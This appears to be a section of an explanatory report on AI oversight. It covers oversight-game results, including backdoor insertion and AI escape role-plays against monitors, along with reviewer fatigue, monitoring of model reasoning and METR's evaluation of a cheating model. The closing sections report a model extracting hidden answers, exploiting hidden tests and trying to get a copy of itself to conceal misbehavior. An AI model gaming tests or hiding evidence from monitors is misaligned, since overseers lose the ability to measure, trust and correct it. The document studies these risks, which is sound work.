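An overseer wins half its games against an opponent with an equal rating and one in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability. They took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
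|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides, but overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a backdoor in a program | Mainly the attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is close to what a judge would achieve by guessing. All four figures already assume the best number of steps of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time will both succeed 64% of the time, which is better than a single step that succeeds half the time. Ten such steps would all succeed only 11% of the time.

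In three of the games, greater ability helped overseers more than adversaries. The fitted lines imply that oversight would become easier in those games if both sides improved equally. The low success rates are therefore concerning if the gap in ability widens, but they do not imply that oversight must weaken whenever AI improves.

In Backdoor Code, which resembles tampering most closely, attackers gained more from greater ability. But the stronger models were only better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector. The result therefore supports capability asymmetry less than the success rate alone suggests.

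The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the adversaries were following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues did not test whether training would produce such behavior.

### When overseers have less time

There is less direct evidence about whether oversight weakens. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen or narrow this gap. AI tools may help people understand the work, but companies may decide that these tools are too expensive or slow to use.

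Sending more cases to human reviewers does not always help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and starts approving cases without properly checking them. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of the problems among 100 cases a day but only 5% among 1,000. If an automatic filter picks out the 100 most suspicious cases and these contain half of all the problems, a reviewer who reads only those catches 45% of the total, compared with 5% for one who receives all 1,000. The paper presents this result as a consequence of assuming that reviewers tire, and does not test the model on people.

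Developers and governments can choose how much checking to do, unlike the difference in ability between systems and their overseers. One reader of Christiano's story suggested an international agreement, perhaps with AI negotiators, to stop development until people understood the technology better. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure he described.

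### Training data and internal inspection

Developers also control what a system learns from and can examine its internal workings, which an employer can't do with a dishonest employee. They can leave examples of cheating out of the training data. *Countdown-Code* found that a few such examples were enough to start some models cheating. But a system needs to know about logs and tests to write software, so developers can't leave that knowledge out.

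Inspecting the network addresses the capability gap between system and overseer more directly. An overseer who can read from the network that the diamond is gone does not need to know how the system fooled the camera. However, none of the detectors in the previous section does this reliably.

A simpler kind of inspection is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring to all tool use in its public release of GPT-6 Astra, but that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers can therefore monitor more of what a model does while learning less from its reasoning.

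### Do real consequences eventually show?

Skeptics can also point out that faked readings do not bring back a missing diamond. The owner will discover the loss when trying to sell it, however convincing the camera images were. Similarly, in Christiano's story, the client discovers the Ponzi scheme when trying to withdraw the money.

This protection depends on how quickly the consequences appear. Suppose hidden failures take six months to surface, and the amount of work that AI systems do doubles every three months. By the time people see the first failures, the systems are doing four times as much work as when the failures occurred.

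One commenter compared the story to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when people were making so much money that they traded products they admitted they did not fully understand. The measurements were eventually corrected, but only after great damage. People could recover from that crisis and write new rules, but they could not do so after the final failure in Christiano's story, because the systems would already have taken control by the time the failure became visible.

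### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating can also distort measurements of a system's abilities, which people need in order to know how far it has outgrown its overseers. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

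In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

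| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because any cheating it missed would count as an honest success. Much of the cheating was specification gaming, but it still corrupts METR's estimate of the model's ability.

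METR nevertheless found the result somewhat reassuring. The model's misbehavior was fairly overt, and OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents during its own use. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

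But METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or had become better at hiding its faults.
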